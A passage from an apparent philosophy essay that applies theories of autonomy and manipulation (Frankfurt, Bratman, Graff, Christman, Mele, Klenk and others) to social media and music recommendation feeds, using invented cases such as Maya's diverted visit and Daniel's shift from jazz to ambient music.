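| She forgets | Unclear | Loss | Loss on this occasion | Loss of attention to her task |
| She changes her mind | No loss | Depends on why she reopened the question | Depends on her reasons and commitments | No loss, unless it conflicts with her longer aims |
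| She wants to stop | Loss | Loss | Loss on this occasion | Loss of attention to her task |
| She planned to relax | No loss | No loss, if it fits her policies | No loss, if it fits her commitments | No loss, unless it conflicts with her longer aims |

Forgetting is a difficult case for Frankfurt. While the video plays, Maya isn't resisting the desire she is acting on, because she isn't thinking about the alternative. By the definition in *Frankfurt's Theory*, she may be acting wantonly, since she isn't acting on a second-order volition. But people also act this way whenever they scratch an itch or hum a tune, and that hardly seems a loss of self-governance.

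One could ask instead what she would have endorsed if she had remembered the message. She would probably have wanted to send it, which would make the visit a loss of self-governance. But she might have decided that her friend could wait, and then her twenty minutes would count as self-governed because of a decision she never made.

The case is simpler on Bratman's account. Maya never gave up her plan, but it stopped guiding her. Graff's conditions lead to a similar verdict. Maya's friend was still waiting, which was a good reason to write, but it no longer motivated her. She neither carried out her decision nor knowingly revoked it.

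The accounts also differ when Maya changes her mind. Suppose she puts off the message because she sees a false post in her feed saying that all trains are running an hour late. She fully endorses her desire to keep watching, so her will is free in Frankfurt's sense. But on Graff's account, she has acted on something that isn't a good reason, because a falsehood can't count in favour of anything.

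Bratman would have a different doubt. If nothing has changed except that a video has appeared, Maya has reopened a question she had already settled. If she knows that in an hour she will wish she had kept to her plan, her change of mind looks more like giving in to temptation.

On all four accounts, there is a loss of self-governance when Maya wants to stop and doesn't. Still, she is better off than Frankfurt's addict, because she seems to have been able to stop. If her friend rang, she would probably pick up at once. Graff treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which suits this case better than a yes or no.

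A visit can go as planned even when the plan is a bad one. In Guo and colleagues' screenshot study, people who came to browse regretted their sessions more than people who came to message and then strayed. Regret is not the same as a loss of autonomy, but the result suggests that people can do what they came to do and still not endorse the visit.

Williams describes something like this from personal experience. The trouble with technology felt more like a GPS with a new destination programmed into it than one that occasionally took a wrong turn. Williams had started thinking up clever posts to collect likes, and had lost sight of the reasons for wanting to communicate with people at all. Someone whose goals had changed in this way could open an app to post a joke, post it and leave, with no intention drift.

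### Feeds and the authentic self

Brown uses Frankfurt's idea to ask whether feeds help people be their authentic selves. Of the several dimensions of authenticity, Brown concentrates on volitional alignment, which means acting on the desires one endorses, and self-understanding, which means knowing what those desires are. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she were a painter, lacks alignment every day she goes to the office. But she can't do much about it until she understands why she is unhappy.

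Brown argues that recommenders foster misalignment "by design" because they learn from behaviour, which doesn't reveal whether a user endorses what she is doing.

This claim is slightly too strong, because a system that can't detect what Maya endorses will still sometimes serve it. How often depends on how much her impulses differ from her considered wishes. The Twitter users' slight preference for ranked tweets over chronological ones suggests that impulses and considered wishes often agree.

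Brown also cites a 2022 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which people could set screen time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

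Brown thinks feeds can help people understand themselves. Friends and relatives often notice things about us that we miss, and a feed can reveal such things too. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic".

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them what is in their minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown answers that House didn't defer to the software, because its recommendations raised a question that she had to answer for herself. Brown adds that it can be sensible to learn from people who resemble us, as when someone deciding whether to have a child asks what parenthood has been like for similar people.

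House's feed could also have misled her. Brown imagines Farah, who sees herself as a progressive Muslim but finds her feed full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her relatives. But the system may have picked those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she would be trying to overcome a conservative side she doesn't have.

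Brown therefore argues that recommenders should explain their choices. If a recommender told Farah that "users like you" enjoyed a post, it would also need to tell her whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her address.

Brown's two dimensions can also conflict. A user with complete control over her feed gets more of what she endorses but may never see anything that makes her question it. House, for example, would probably not have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests controls that first tell users about a pattern, such as often engaging with posts popular in a certain group, and then ask if they want more.

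One journalist's story and two invented cases can't show how often people learn something true about themselves from feeds. But a diverted visit can do both harm and good. Maya may leave her friend waiting and also realise, while watching the axe videos, that she misses working with her hands. She still didn't choose to leave the message unsent, though that doesn't make her discovery false. Whether the wish to work with her hands is really her own depends partly on how it formed.

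### Does the reflective self deserve the last word?

Frankfurt and Brown both give priority to the reflective self, as does the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. But Maya may want to be asleep by midnight mainly because her colleagues admire people who get up early. Her reflective preference might then come from what others approve of, while her impulses are closer to what she enjoys.

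Graff takes this problem seriously. A standard example in philosophy is the "deferential wife", who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was raised to. Her desires do not conflict, so she passes Frankfurt's test, yet it would be strange to call her autonomous. Brown's lawyer could be in the same position if her parents had raised her to look down on painting. She might then sincerely endorse her legal career and treat her urge to paint as a weakness.

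Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. A second-order desire is still a desire, so one can ask whether Maya endorses that one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that the regress stops when a person identifies decisively with a desire. That may be so, but it doesn't resolve the case of the deferential wife, who can identify with her desires as decisively as anyone.

Bratman argues instead that policies have authority because they hold a person's life together over time, not because they are higher-order desires. This explains why Maya's bedtime might count for more than a passing wish, even if she thinks equally hard about both. But other people can press a policy on someone, and it may efficiently organise her life around their wishes.

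Graff requires that a person's reasons be good, so that the account doesn't rely entirely on what goes on inside the person's head. Someone then has to decide which reasons are good. Some philosophers think good reasons are based on what a person would want after rational deliberation, while others think some aims are mistaken however much the person deliberates. Graff chooses not to take a side. A company that took the second view could tell Maya that bridges are better for her than axes.

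The objection is weaker than it looks because outside influences shape impulses too. A ranking system may have shaped Maya's appetite for axe videos as much as her colleagues shaped her bedtime. If outside influence discredits her considered wishes, it should also discredit her impulses.

Giving impulses some weight is also not enough to defend a feed that people can't put down. In the earlier example of the two-selves model, the user lost 1 on each of the very moreish feed's 2.5 unwanted items and gained 2.5 from the rest, which left her with no net gain.

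Suppose we count impulsive pleasure after all, and each unwanted item gives her 0.6 of it. Each item then leaves her only 0.4 worse off, and the visit is worth 2.5 − (2.5 × 0.4) = 1.5. That is still positive, but less than the 2.5 she got from the original feed. The moreish feed would be better for her only if the pleasure of each extra item were worth more than what she would otherwise have done with the time.

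The reflective self does have a wider view. At breakfast, Maya can compare the pleasure of last night's videos with how tired she feels, whereas while watching she is mostly aware of the video. She can still get it wrong, perhaps because pleasures seem smaller once they are over. Her breakfast answer probably deserves more weight than her midnight one, but a designer shouldn't treat it as infallible.

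### Changing one's mind

People who never revised their intentions would not be especially autonomous, because they would be bound by whatever they happened to decide first. If Maya drops her plan because the feed offered her something better, she may be governing herself as well as she ever does, and it would be odd to call the feed a threat to her autonomy.

Graff and Bratman could both accept this. Graff expects autonomous people to change their commitments as they learn more, and asks only that they revoke a decision knowingly. Maya can revise her plan only if she has it in mind. She revises it when she decides that her friend can wait, but not when she forgets it. The studies of drift mostly can't distinguish these cases. Guo and colleagues found sessions that began with an intention to communicate but included something other than messaging, and the screenshots didn't show whether the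 person had reconsidered.

It is harder to judge how much a revision counts when it depends on a mood. Graff notes that an influence can work by inducing a passing state of mind, or by coming when a person is already in one. In an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, someone describes starving children so vividly that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. This can be perfectly acceptable. Graff then supposes that the listener has limited money to give and has already decided, after long thought, to give it to the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this and brings up the children anyway offers a real reason, but makes it harder for the listener to stick to a considered decision.

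Feeds could do this often. Graff argues that they may detect moods from signs a friend would miss, such as how someone scrolls, and that they lack a friend's restraint about when to use that information. If a ranking system detected that Maya lingers on slow, soothing videos when she is tired, it could show her the axe when she is most ready to decide that she deserves a rest. Graff offers this as a plausible risk and leaves a full review of the evidence to later work.

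However, Maya may deserve a rest. Tiredness is sometimes a good reason to stop running errands, and everyone decides in some mood, so disqualifying any decision made in a passing mood would rule out most decisions. A better test is whether she stands by the decision once the mood has gone. Graff says that Alice, who bought concert tickets in a fit of insecurity, may later feel alienated from her choice. But later feelings can mislead too. If Maya's friend complains about the wait, guilt may make Maya disown a decision that was reasonable when she made it.

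### Is twenty minutes too little to matter?

Autonomy on one occasion differs from autonomy over a life. This distinction partly answers the objection that it is absurd to call each lapse a loss of autonomy when most people lose twenty minutes to something every day. Graff, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, is mainly interested in autonomy over a life, which Raz describes as being part author of one's own life. On that view, the pattern of a person's choices matters far more than a single evening.

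Total minutes are a poor guide to the pattern. Suppose Maya drifts for twenty minutes on 300 evenings in a year, when she would otherwise have done nothing in particular. She loses 100 hours but breaks no commitment. Now suppose she drifts on only 60 evenings, but each time she misses the French practice she had promised herself. She loses 20 hours, and at the end of the year she can't speak French. Her life has gone less as she decided it should in the second case, although she spent a fifth as much time on the videos.

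Graff accepts that some people's projects don't require them to spend their evenings in any particular way. Even a great deal of drift may have little effect on these people's autonomy over their lives. But drift can also weaken the commitment it interferes with. If Alice keeps failing to practise, Graff suggests, she may start to doubt that she wants to learn French, and eventually stop seeing herself as someone curious about languages. The way she spends her evenings would then no longer conflict with her commitments, because she would have given one up.

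This hypothesis is about months or years, but the studies of drift were much shorter. To test it, researchers would have to ask people about their projects at the start of a year, measure how often visits displaced work on those projects, and find out at the end of the year what had become of them.

People also neglected their French before feeds existed. The philosophers Nys and Engelen make a similar point against accounts that focus on the influence itself, arguing that accidents of our surroundings often lead us away from rational choices anyway. Graff replies that the concern is whether the feed leaves people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, even if they would not be perfectly autonomous without it. For Maya, that means comparing her 60 missed evenings with the number she would have missed without the feed.

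None of this makes the single visit self-governed. If Maya wanted to stop and didn't, she failed to direct her own conduct for a few minutes, even if her life is no worse for it. The visit might also matter for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Her friend may have waited on a cold platform for an hour, which would have been just as unpleasant if Maya had been late on purpose.

### What not noticing adds

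Maya can carry out, revise or abandon her intention only while she remembers it. Graff quotes Raz's view that people with projects must be aware of having them and of how far they have progressed. The same seems true of a small errand. Forgetting removes the chance to reconsider, so it can't be excused as a change of mind.

Later approval doesn't restore that chance. Suppose Maya remembers the message after closing the app, learns that her friend's own train was late, and is glad she rested instead. She may endorse how she spent the time, but she didn't decide to spend it that way.

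Still, a person can be aware of losing self-governance. When Maya wants to stop but continues, she knows what is happening. In some ways she is worse off than when she forgets, because a reminder wouldn't help her.

Over a longer period, the comparison can go the other way. As Williams observes, people who know they aren't living by their chosen values can, in principle, correct the error. If Maya keeps failing to stop, she has a reason to install a lock or move the app off her home screen, but she has no reason to change anything if she keeps forgetting things and never finds out.

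Williams worries most about a deeper loss, in which people become less able to work out their aims. A single forgotten message is not evidence of this, because Maya can know what kind of friend she wants to be and still forget to write. Showing this loss would require evidence that heavy use of feeds weakens people's ability to reflect, and research on short videos and attention has not established lasting harm of that kind.

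What Maya is unaware of also matters. Losing track of time can be harmless, even welcome, when nothing else needs doing. She can also make it harmless by setting an alarm for her message before she opens the app, much as the Twitter user relied on a calendar's beep. She can then forget about the message while she watches, and when the alarm goes off, she can send it or decide that her friend can wait.

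## When a preference shaped by recommendations is still one's own

Suppose the axe videos lead Maya to take up woodworking. The hobby can still be hers, even though she had no interest in tools before the app showed her the first video. She learned to love swimming from her father, and a flatmate taught her to like spicy food. If tastes with an outside cause didn't count as her own, she would have hardly any.

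*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) starts from the difficulty that no person is self-made, so a theory of autonomy has to explain which of our preferences count as our own despite the influences behind them. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) calls it "absurdly strong" to demand that a person be the only cause of her desires. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) applies this point to recommendation systems, arguing that a suggestion can lead someone to an option she would never have considered and still not threaten her autonomy. Anyone who objects to the feed's influence on Maya therefore has to explain how it differs from her father's influence.

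### A taste that comes with its own approval

On accounts like Frankfurt's, whether a desire that moves a person is her own depends on whether she now endorses it, whatever its origin. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) retells an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows why this test can seem to count too many desires as a person's own.

Pat was a mediocre father who spent years turning himself into a good one. Paul was a selfish father and content to be one. One night, while Paul slept, scientists gave him many of Pat's values and erased those of his own that competed with them. In the morning, Paul was surprised to care so much about his daughter and so little about the new car he had wanted. He thought it over, concluded that he had grown tired of his selfish ways, and took out a large loan to pay for her first year at college.

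Pat and Paul now have similar values, reason equally well and approve of what they are doing. If autonomy depended only on facts about the present, they would be equally autonomous, although only Pat seems to have made his decision freely. Paul's approval is poor evidence of autonomy because the scientists also installed the standards by which he judges his new values. Requiring him to approve of those standards too wouldn't help, since the scientists could also install that approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists conditions on a person's history among the replies to this problem.

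Some philosophers accept that the two men are equally autonomous, and in *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) interprets Frankfurt as one of them. The case for this view is that nobody designs the character they start life with, and that Paul can defend his decision as well as Pat can. But the view also implies that if a company could instil both a taste and users' approval of that taste, it would leave their autonomy intact.

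### Why a desire's history might matter

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argues that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and this identification is procedurally independent. Procedural independence rules out influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect, such as hypnosis and subliminal messages, but allows those that improve it, such as a good education. Dworkin recognised that it is hard to draw this line without simply deciding case by case.

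Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) offers a partial answer. It calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only if it stays hidden from her. In an example from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience want some at the interval, thinking it is because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may find their own reasons to want it or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. In either case, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. An influence that merely goes unnoticed is not covert. Most preferences form without conscious thought, and it would be strange to say that hunger undermines autonomy because nobody decides to feel it.

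Under the original version of Christman's test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be minimally rational and not deceiving herself, and nothing can have inhibited her reflection.

Christman later changed the test. A 2009 version, which Quante describes in *Autonomous by default* (2012), concerns a person's basic values and commitments. A value fails if she would feel alienated from it when she considered it in light of how she came to have it, meaning that she could not accept it as part of her life story. She doesn't have to approve of it wholeheartedly. Quante objects that Christman leaves it unclear whether mild alienation is enough to fail the test or only vehement rejection.

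Weimer raises the more serious problem that people can only imagine their reaction with the minds they have now. If Paul learned what the scientists had done, he might judge it by Pat's values and thank them.

Mele looks instead at whether the process left the person any control. In Weimer's summary of Mele's developed account, a person is compelled to have a value if he acquired it in a way that bypassed his ability to assess and revise his values, and he is now practically unable to give it up. There are exceptions, such as when he arranged the bypassing himself.

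Neither half of this condition is enough on its own to undermine someone's autonomy. Ordinary influences bypass people's control all the time. In an example De Marco quotes, bad digestion briefly affects someone's attention as he makes a decision. And a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children and still govern himself.

A desire that someone chose carefully can later stop being her own. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of the desire. Weimer adds a second specialist, who could quit if she judged it best, but whose addiction stops her from ever thinking rationally about whether to quit. Weimer concludes that a desire is a person's own only if she can recognise when it needs reconsidering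 and act on what she decides.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, discusses a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them too sour to eat. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a process like this has shaped it to fit what seems possible. The fox illustrates a problem with judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, he would lose nothing if someone kept the grapes from him, even though he dislikes them only because he believes he can't have them.

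A platform could make the same mistake if it stopped showing jazz, waited until its users lost interest, and then cited low demand to justify the decision.

Elster doesn't object to every adjustment of this kind. Someone who moves inland may decide to take up hiking because there is no sea to swim in, and Elster calls this kind of deliberate change "character planning". Colburn distinguishes it from the fox's case by whether the influence is covert. The hiker can admit that she changed her hobby because the sea is far away, but if the fox admitted that he calls the grapes sour only because they are out of reach, he couldn't go on sincerely believing it.

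### From jazz to ambient music

Daniel, a hypothetical listener, plays music every day. In January a researcher offers him equal numbers of jazz and ambient tracks, and he picks jazz 80% of the time. In December he picks ambient 80% of the time, and he is happy with the change. The change could have happened in three ways.

In one version, Daniel's friend Ines plays him ambient records on Sunday afternoons because she loves them and hopes he will too. In another, he searches his music app for something quieter to work to. The app's feed, here called the curiosity feed, suggests ambient music. He likes it, and the feed offers him more while continuing to recommend jazz.

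In the last version, the retention feed, Daniel never looks for anything new. His app trains its ranking system to maximise long-term listening, and people who like ambient music tend to leave it on for hours and rarely cancel their subscriptions. The system learns that people often listen more after it gradually replaces jazz with ambient, so it does this in Daniel's recommendations.

The philosophers did not write about Daniel, so the answers below are judgements about how their tests would apply.

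| Question | Friend | Curiosity feed | Retention feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he now endorse the taste? (Frankfurt) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did anything subvert his ability to reflect? (Dworkin) | No | No | Probably not |
| Did the influence have to stay hidden to explain the taste? (Colburn) | No | No | Probably not |
| Would he have resisted the process if he had attended to it? (Christman, 1991) | No | No | Quite possibly |
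| Would he feel alienated from the taste if he knew its history? (Christman, 2009) | No | No | Probably not |
| Did the taste bypass his control, and is he now stuck with it? (Mele) | No | No | No, if he can still return to jazz |
| Did he lose interest in jazz because it seemed unavailable? (Elster) | No | No | Possibly |

The retention feed does better on these tests than one might expect. The company's interest in keeping subscribers explains why Daniel heard so much ambient music, but doesn't fully explain why he likes it. The music would sound the same to him if he learned of this motive. Perhaps he likes it only because he has heard it so often, and would stop liking it if he realised this, but the same could be true of the records Ines plays him.

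The two versions of Christman's test can give different results for the retention feed. Suppose Daniel would have deleted the app in January if someone had told him what it was going to do. He would then have resisted the process, so by the 1991 version his taste is not his own. But in December he might resent the company and still love the music. By the later version the taste would then be his own, provided a taste in music is important enough to fall under a test about basic values.

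The later version seems more plausible here. A man who took up running because a bully mocked his weight can hate the bully and still think of himself as a runner. But Weimer's objection applies here too, because Daniel would be judging his new taste after a year of listening to what the feed selected.

This is more serious when the feed has also changed many of the person's other values. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators have implanted only a strong desire to punch her friend. Judith can judge that desire by her other values, which are intact, and may well reject it, whereas Paul can judge his new values only by other new values. Daniel is more like Judith. If he has always wanted music to bring him together with other people, he can notice that ambient music mostly keeps him at home.

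Suppose the retention feed also shows Daniel posts by people who say that jazz is for show-offs and that serious listeners outgrow it. If these posts persuade him, the same process has produced both his taste and his approval of it. He is still far better off than Paul, since he can dispute the posts and remembers what he used to think, but his approval is now weaker evidence that the taste is his own.

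Elster's question is harder to answer for Daniel than for the fox, because Daniel can still search for jazz while the fox can't reach the grapes. But Daniel might decide that jazz is dull because the feed now offers him only dull jazz. A researcher could test this by giving him good jazz for a month. If he still preferred ambient music, his preference would probably not depend on the poor selection.

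On another approach, the origins of a desire are irrelevant. *Autonomy and History* describes the philosopher Mikhail Valdman's view that a desire is autonomous only if the person has made it her own by deliberately deciding that it is worth maintaining and acting on, and objects that this requires too much. Daniel's case supports the objection, since he has probably never deliberately decided whether to keep liking ambient music, even in the version where he learned to like it from Ines.

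Daniel's taste can therefore be his own even if the company should not have steered him towards it. Any wrong would lie in how the company treated him.

### Wishes about how one's tastes should change

Daniel may also have second-order desires, such as a wish to enjoy jazz again. Ashton and Franklin call these "meta-preferences" in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine.

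People also have preferences about how their tastes change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Daniel might be glad for friends to influence his taste in music but object to software doing it to keep him subscribed. He might also welcome a feed that broadened his taste but not one that replaced it. Ashton and Franklin argue that recommenders should respect these preferences, because the same change can be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another. Knowing what caused a change is therefore not enough to tell whether a person would welcome it.

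One proposal is that a recommender able to predict its effects on preferences should tell users how an item would change them and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it told a user that she seemed to like 1970s musicals, she could say whether this was true of her more generally.

Consent fits well with the accounts based on a preference's history. Mele makes an exception for changes that people arrange themselves, and asking Daniel in January would actually answer the question that is only hypothetical in Christman's test.

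But asking Daniel to approve each track would not work. The ambient share of his choices rose from 20% to 80%. If 1,200 tracks contributed equally, each raised that share by only 0.05 percentage points. He would have little reason to refuse any of them, so he could consent 1,200 times without considering the change as a whole. It would be better to tell him every few months which way his taste seemed to be moving and ask if he wanted to continue. The system would need more than his listening records to do this.

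Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This stability offers some protection against a single tempting item, but less against a feed that someone uses every day for a year. A platform could hold Daniel to the wishes he recorded in January, but then he could never learn that they were mistaken.

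Past influences shape these wishes too. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman much like the deferential wife doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. A system that respected her wish about her desires would help make her more obedient. Asking people how they want to change would still protect many of them from changes they would hate, but it can't be the only standard.

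### Is there a neutral feed to compare with?

Another proposal compares how a person's tastes changed with how they would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues do this by treating preferences formed under a random feed as one of their "safe" reference points. Ideally, they would have compared real users with people who could see and consider everything on offer, but nobody can do that, so they use a random feed instead.

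But someone has to decide what "random" means. In a catalogue of 1,000 tracks, for example, ten ambient artists might have made 700 and 90 jazz musicians the other 300.

| How the feed picks each track | Ambient | Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Every track is equally likely | 70% | 30% |
| It picks an artist at random, then one of their tracks | 10% | 90% |
| It picks a genre at random, then a track | 50% | 50% |

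All three feeds are random, but one might draw Daniel towards ambient music while another would keep him listening to jazz. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the feeds that maximised engagement. Having no feed would not be a neutral comparison either, because friends, radio stations and record shops also select what people hear.

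Even if a neutral feed existed, the changes that happened under it might be bad. A man left to himself might slide into gambling, and a feed that drew him towards football or cooking instead would look like a distortion. People with few options often lower their hopes without any software encouraging them. If we treat those lowered hopes as the safe outcome, we have to be suspicious of a feed that shows them something better. Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kinds of change is promising, but they find the random feed unsatisfactory because it ignores what users want.

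Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They use "safe" to mean only that they trust a change not to be particularly problematic, and they say no one should want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. They combine several imperfect standards because they don't fully trust any one of them.

A company also doesn't need a neutral feed to compare two feeds it could run. The table below uses the results for the four systems that Carroll and colleagues trained directly on simulated users. The first column gives engagement alone. The others add the value of the same items under users' initial preferences, the preferences they would have had with a random feed, or both. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

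| System | Engagement alone | Plus initial preferences | Plus random-feed preferences | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | 7.49 | 7.41 | 6.40 | 6.33 |
| Next choice | 5.71 | 7.70 | 7.72 | 9.69 |
| Next choice with penalty | 6.20 | 9.81 | 9.30 | 12.90 |
| Long run with penalty | 5.28 | 11.49 | 9.85 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run system ranks first on engagement alone. It ranks last when either or both reference points are added, and the other three systems keep the same order. Someone who rejected the random feed as a standard would therefore still choose the same system. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained the penalised systems to do well on these scores, and real feeds might not rank so consistently.

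A music company could make a similar comparison with real listeners. It could give half of them the retention feed and half a feed that picks only the next track, then test everyone's tastes outside the app after a year. It could also tell listeners how their feed had worked and ask whether they were glad of any change in their tastes. If the retention feed had moved people further towards ambient music than the other feed had, and more of them wanted their old tastes back, this would count against the retention feed without anyone having to define a neutral one.

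The experiment would measure average effects, so Daniel could not learn from it whether he would have come to like ambient music anyway. It also would not show that the better feed was good enough, because both feeds might have made people's tastes narrower than they wanted. In that case, the company would need to design a third.

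## Whether unintended steering counts as manipulation

Suppose the engineers behind Maya's app only wanted longer visits and never thought about errands like hers. Some people watched the axe video for a long time because it made them forget what they had come to do. The system counts that time in the video's favour, so it learns to show people things that make them forget. The feed then exploits a weakness that nobody at the company meant to exploit, and philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation.

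Manipulation usually means wrongfully steering someone without using force or honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces it with the example of Irving, who has failed to talk Tonya out of her plans and doesn't want to force her. He might instead charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks, or make her feel guilty. His case is easy to classify because he knows he is steering her.

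A definition of manipulation also has to exclude people who influence someone innocently. Suppose Maya sees no video on her first screen but gets a message from another friend, Leo, inviting her to a concert. They chat for the same twenty minutes, and she forgets to send her arrival time. Leo didn't know she was in the middle of something. Graff has a similar case, in which Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her out while her feed is making her insecure. Nobody would accuse Brandon of manipulating her. If the axe video is manipulative and Leo's message is not, the difference can't lie in the effect on Maya, which was the same both times.

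### Accounts that require an intention

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her decision. People usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them, but when they discover they have been manipulated, they feel "played", because they realise that they hadn't understood their own motives.

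A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative on this account, since the arrangement is supposed to work without customers noticing, while a nutrition label is not, because it helps them think. Susser and colleagues add that a greater benefit can sometimes justify manipulation.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers that a manipulator can operate. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the situation, desires respond to reasons, and emotions help a person notice what matters. A manipulator tries to lead someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. If Leo tells Maya a false rumour that he believes, he doesn't manipulate her, because he is trying to tell her the truth.

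The axe video didn't make Maya believe anything false, but it made her forget the most relevant fact in her situation, that a friend was waiting. Noggle's later book, *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Forgetting a waiting friend because of a video could be such a mistake.

Under either of the first two definitions, Leo did not manipulate Maya, and neither did the company if it only wanted longer visits. The answer would change if an engineer had noticed that videos made people forget their errands and had designed the first screen to cause this. Maya's experience would be the same in both cases, so under these definitions, whether she was manipulated depends on facts she cannot check.

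### Whose intention would it be?

Graff considers three places to look for the missing intention, starting with the company as a whole. Many philosophers think a group's intentions are nothing more than those of its members, and outsiders have little evidence of what a company intends because companies carefully control their public statements. Nys and Engelen cite Google's advice to app makers to "consider multiple monetization models" as a sign of manipulative intent. Graff replies that the advice doesn't show what kinds of influence Google has in mind.

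The second place to look for an intention is the minds of individual employees. But the steering may result from several teams' separate decisions. One may have put videos on the opening screen, another may have raised the weight on viewing time, and a third may have removed a reminder about unsent drafts. An organisation may be able to foresee a harm that no single member could have foreseen. The third place is the algorithm itself, but Graff thinks critics of feeds shouldn't rest their case on software having intentions, because whether it can is so disputed.

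Graff may be too pessimistic about companies, since internal documents sometimes show what managers decided and why. Yet a complete record wouldn't settle Maya's case, because it would show that the company intended longer visits, not that it intended to exploit her forgetfulness. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt go further and argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent. It arises, they argue, from many people's combined actions and can't be traced to any one person's intentions.

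### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, keeps only part of the intention requirement. A manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons she may have for doing so. The manipulator doesn't have to hide anything or mean to exploit a weakness.

Someone can be careless in this sense and still plan elaborately. Klenk later renamed this carelessness "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the old word suggested lazy people instead of schemers. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares it to Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants to communicate something false.

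We can test a feature for carelessness by asking whether its designers would have chosen it even if it had shown users no reason to act. Klenk applies this test to the reminders in the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers send them to show people that they have reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would send them anyway because reminders increase use of the app.

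The engineers behind Maya's app probably fail this test. They wanted people to watch more, and they chose a ranking that had this effect. They would presumably have kept it if it had worked equally well without giving anyone a reason to watch. Leo passes because his question tells Maya about the concert, which is her reason to reply. He would have done worse if he had written "You won't BELIEVE what just happened" only to get her to answer.

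A well-meaning company could also manipulate its users. Klenk points out that parents and policymakers may care a great deal about what people have reason to do, yet choose whatever method works best without caring whether it reveals those reasons to them. A company that surveyed its users and showed them only videos they were later glad to have watched could be manipulative in the same way.

Critics may object that this makes most of commerce manipulative, since sellers rarely choose their methods to help buyers see reasons. Klenk accepts that many economic exchanges may count, but denies that manipulation is always wrong. Parents, for example, often manipulate young children and do nothing wrong. This reply is consistent, but it departs from the usual sense of the word, in which calling the feed manipulative would mean that Maya had grounds for complaint against the company. In Klenk's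 sense, we would still have to find out whether she did.

### Why the video was there

In another chapter of the 2022 collection, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson focus on the influence rather than the manipulator's state of mind. They first consider a problem with judging influence only by its effects. In their example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels a rush of anxiety and changes her step. The mud has given her a false belief, a pointless desire and an unwarranted fear, but it hasn't manipulated her.

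Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that something's behaviour or features manipulate a person only if they exist partly because they tend to influence her, or others like her, in that way. Jane's fear of cracks doesn't explain why the mud looks like one. Leo's message would distract Maya, but that isn't why he sent it when he did. He would have sent it even if she had been at home with nothing to do.

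The condition does not require a conscious plan. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, without consciously wanting to make them feel guilty. Pepp and colleagues think she still gives the presents partly because they tend to cause guilt. They say the same of Facebook's advertising system, which shows a user a particular advertisement because she is likely to click on it.

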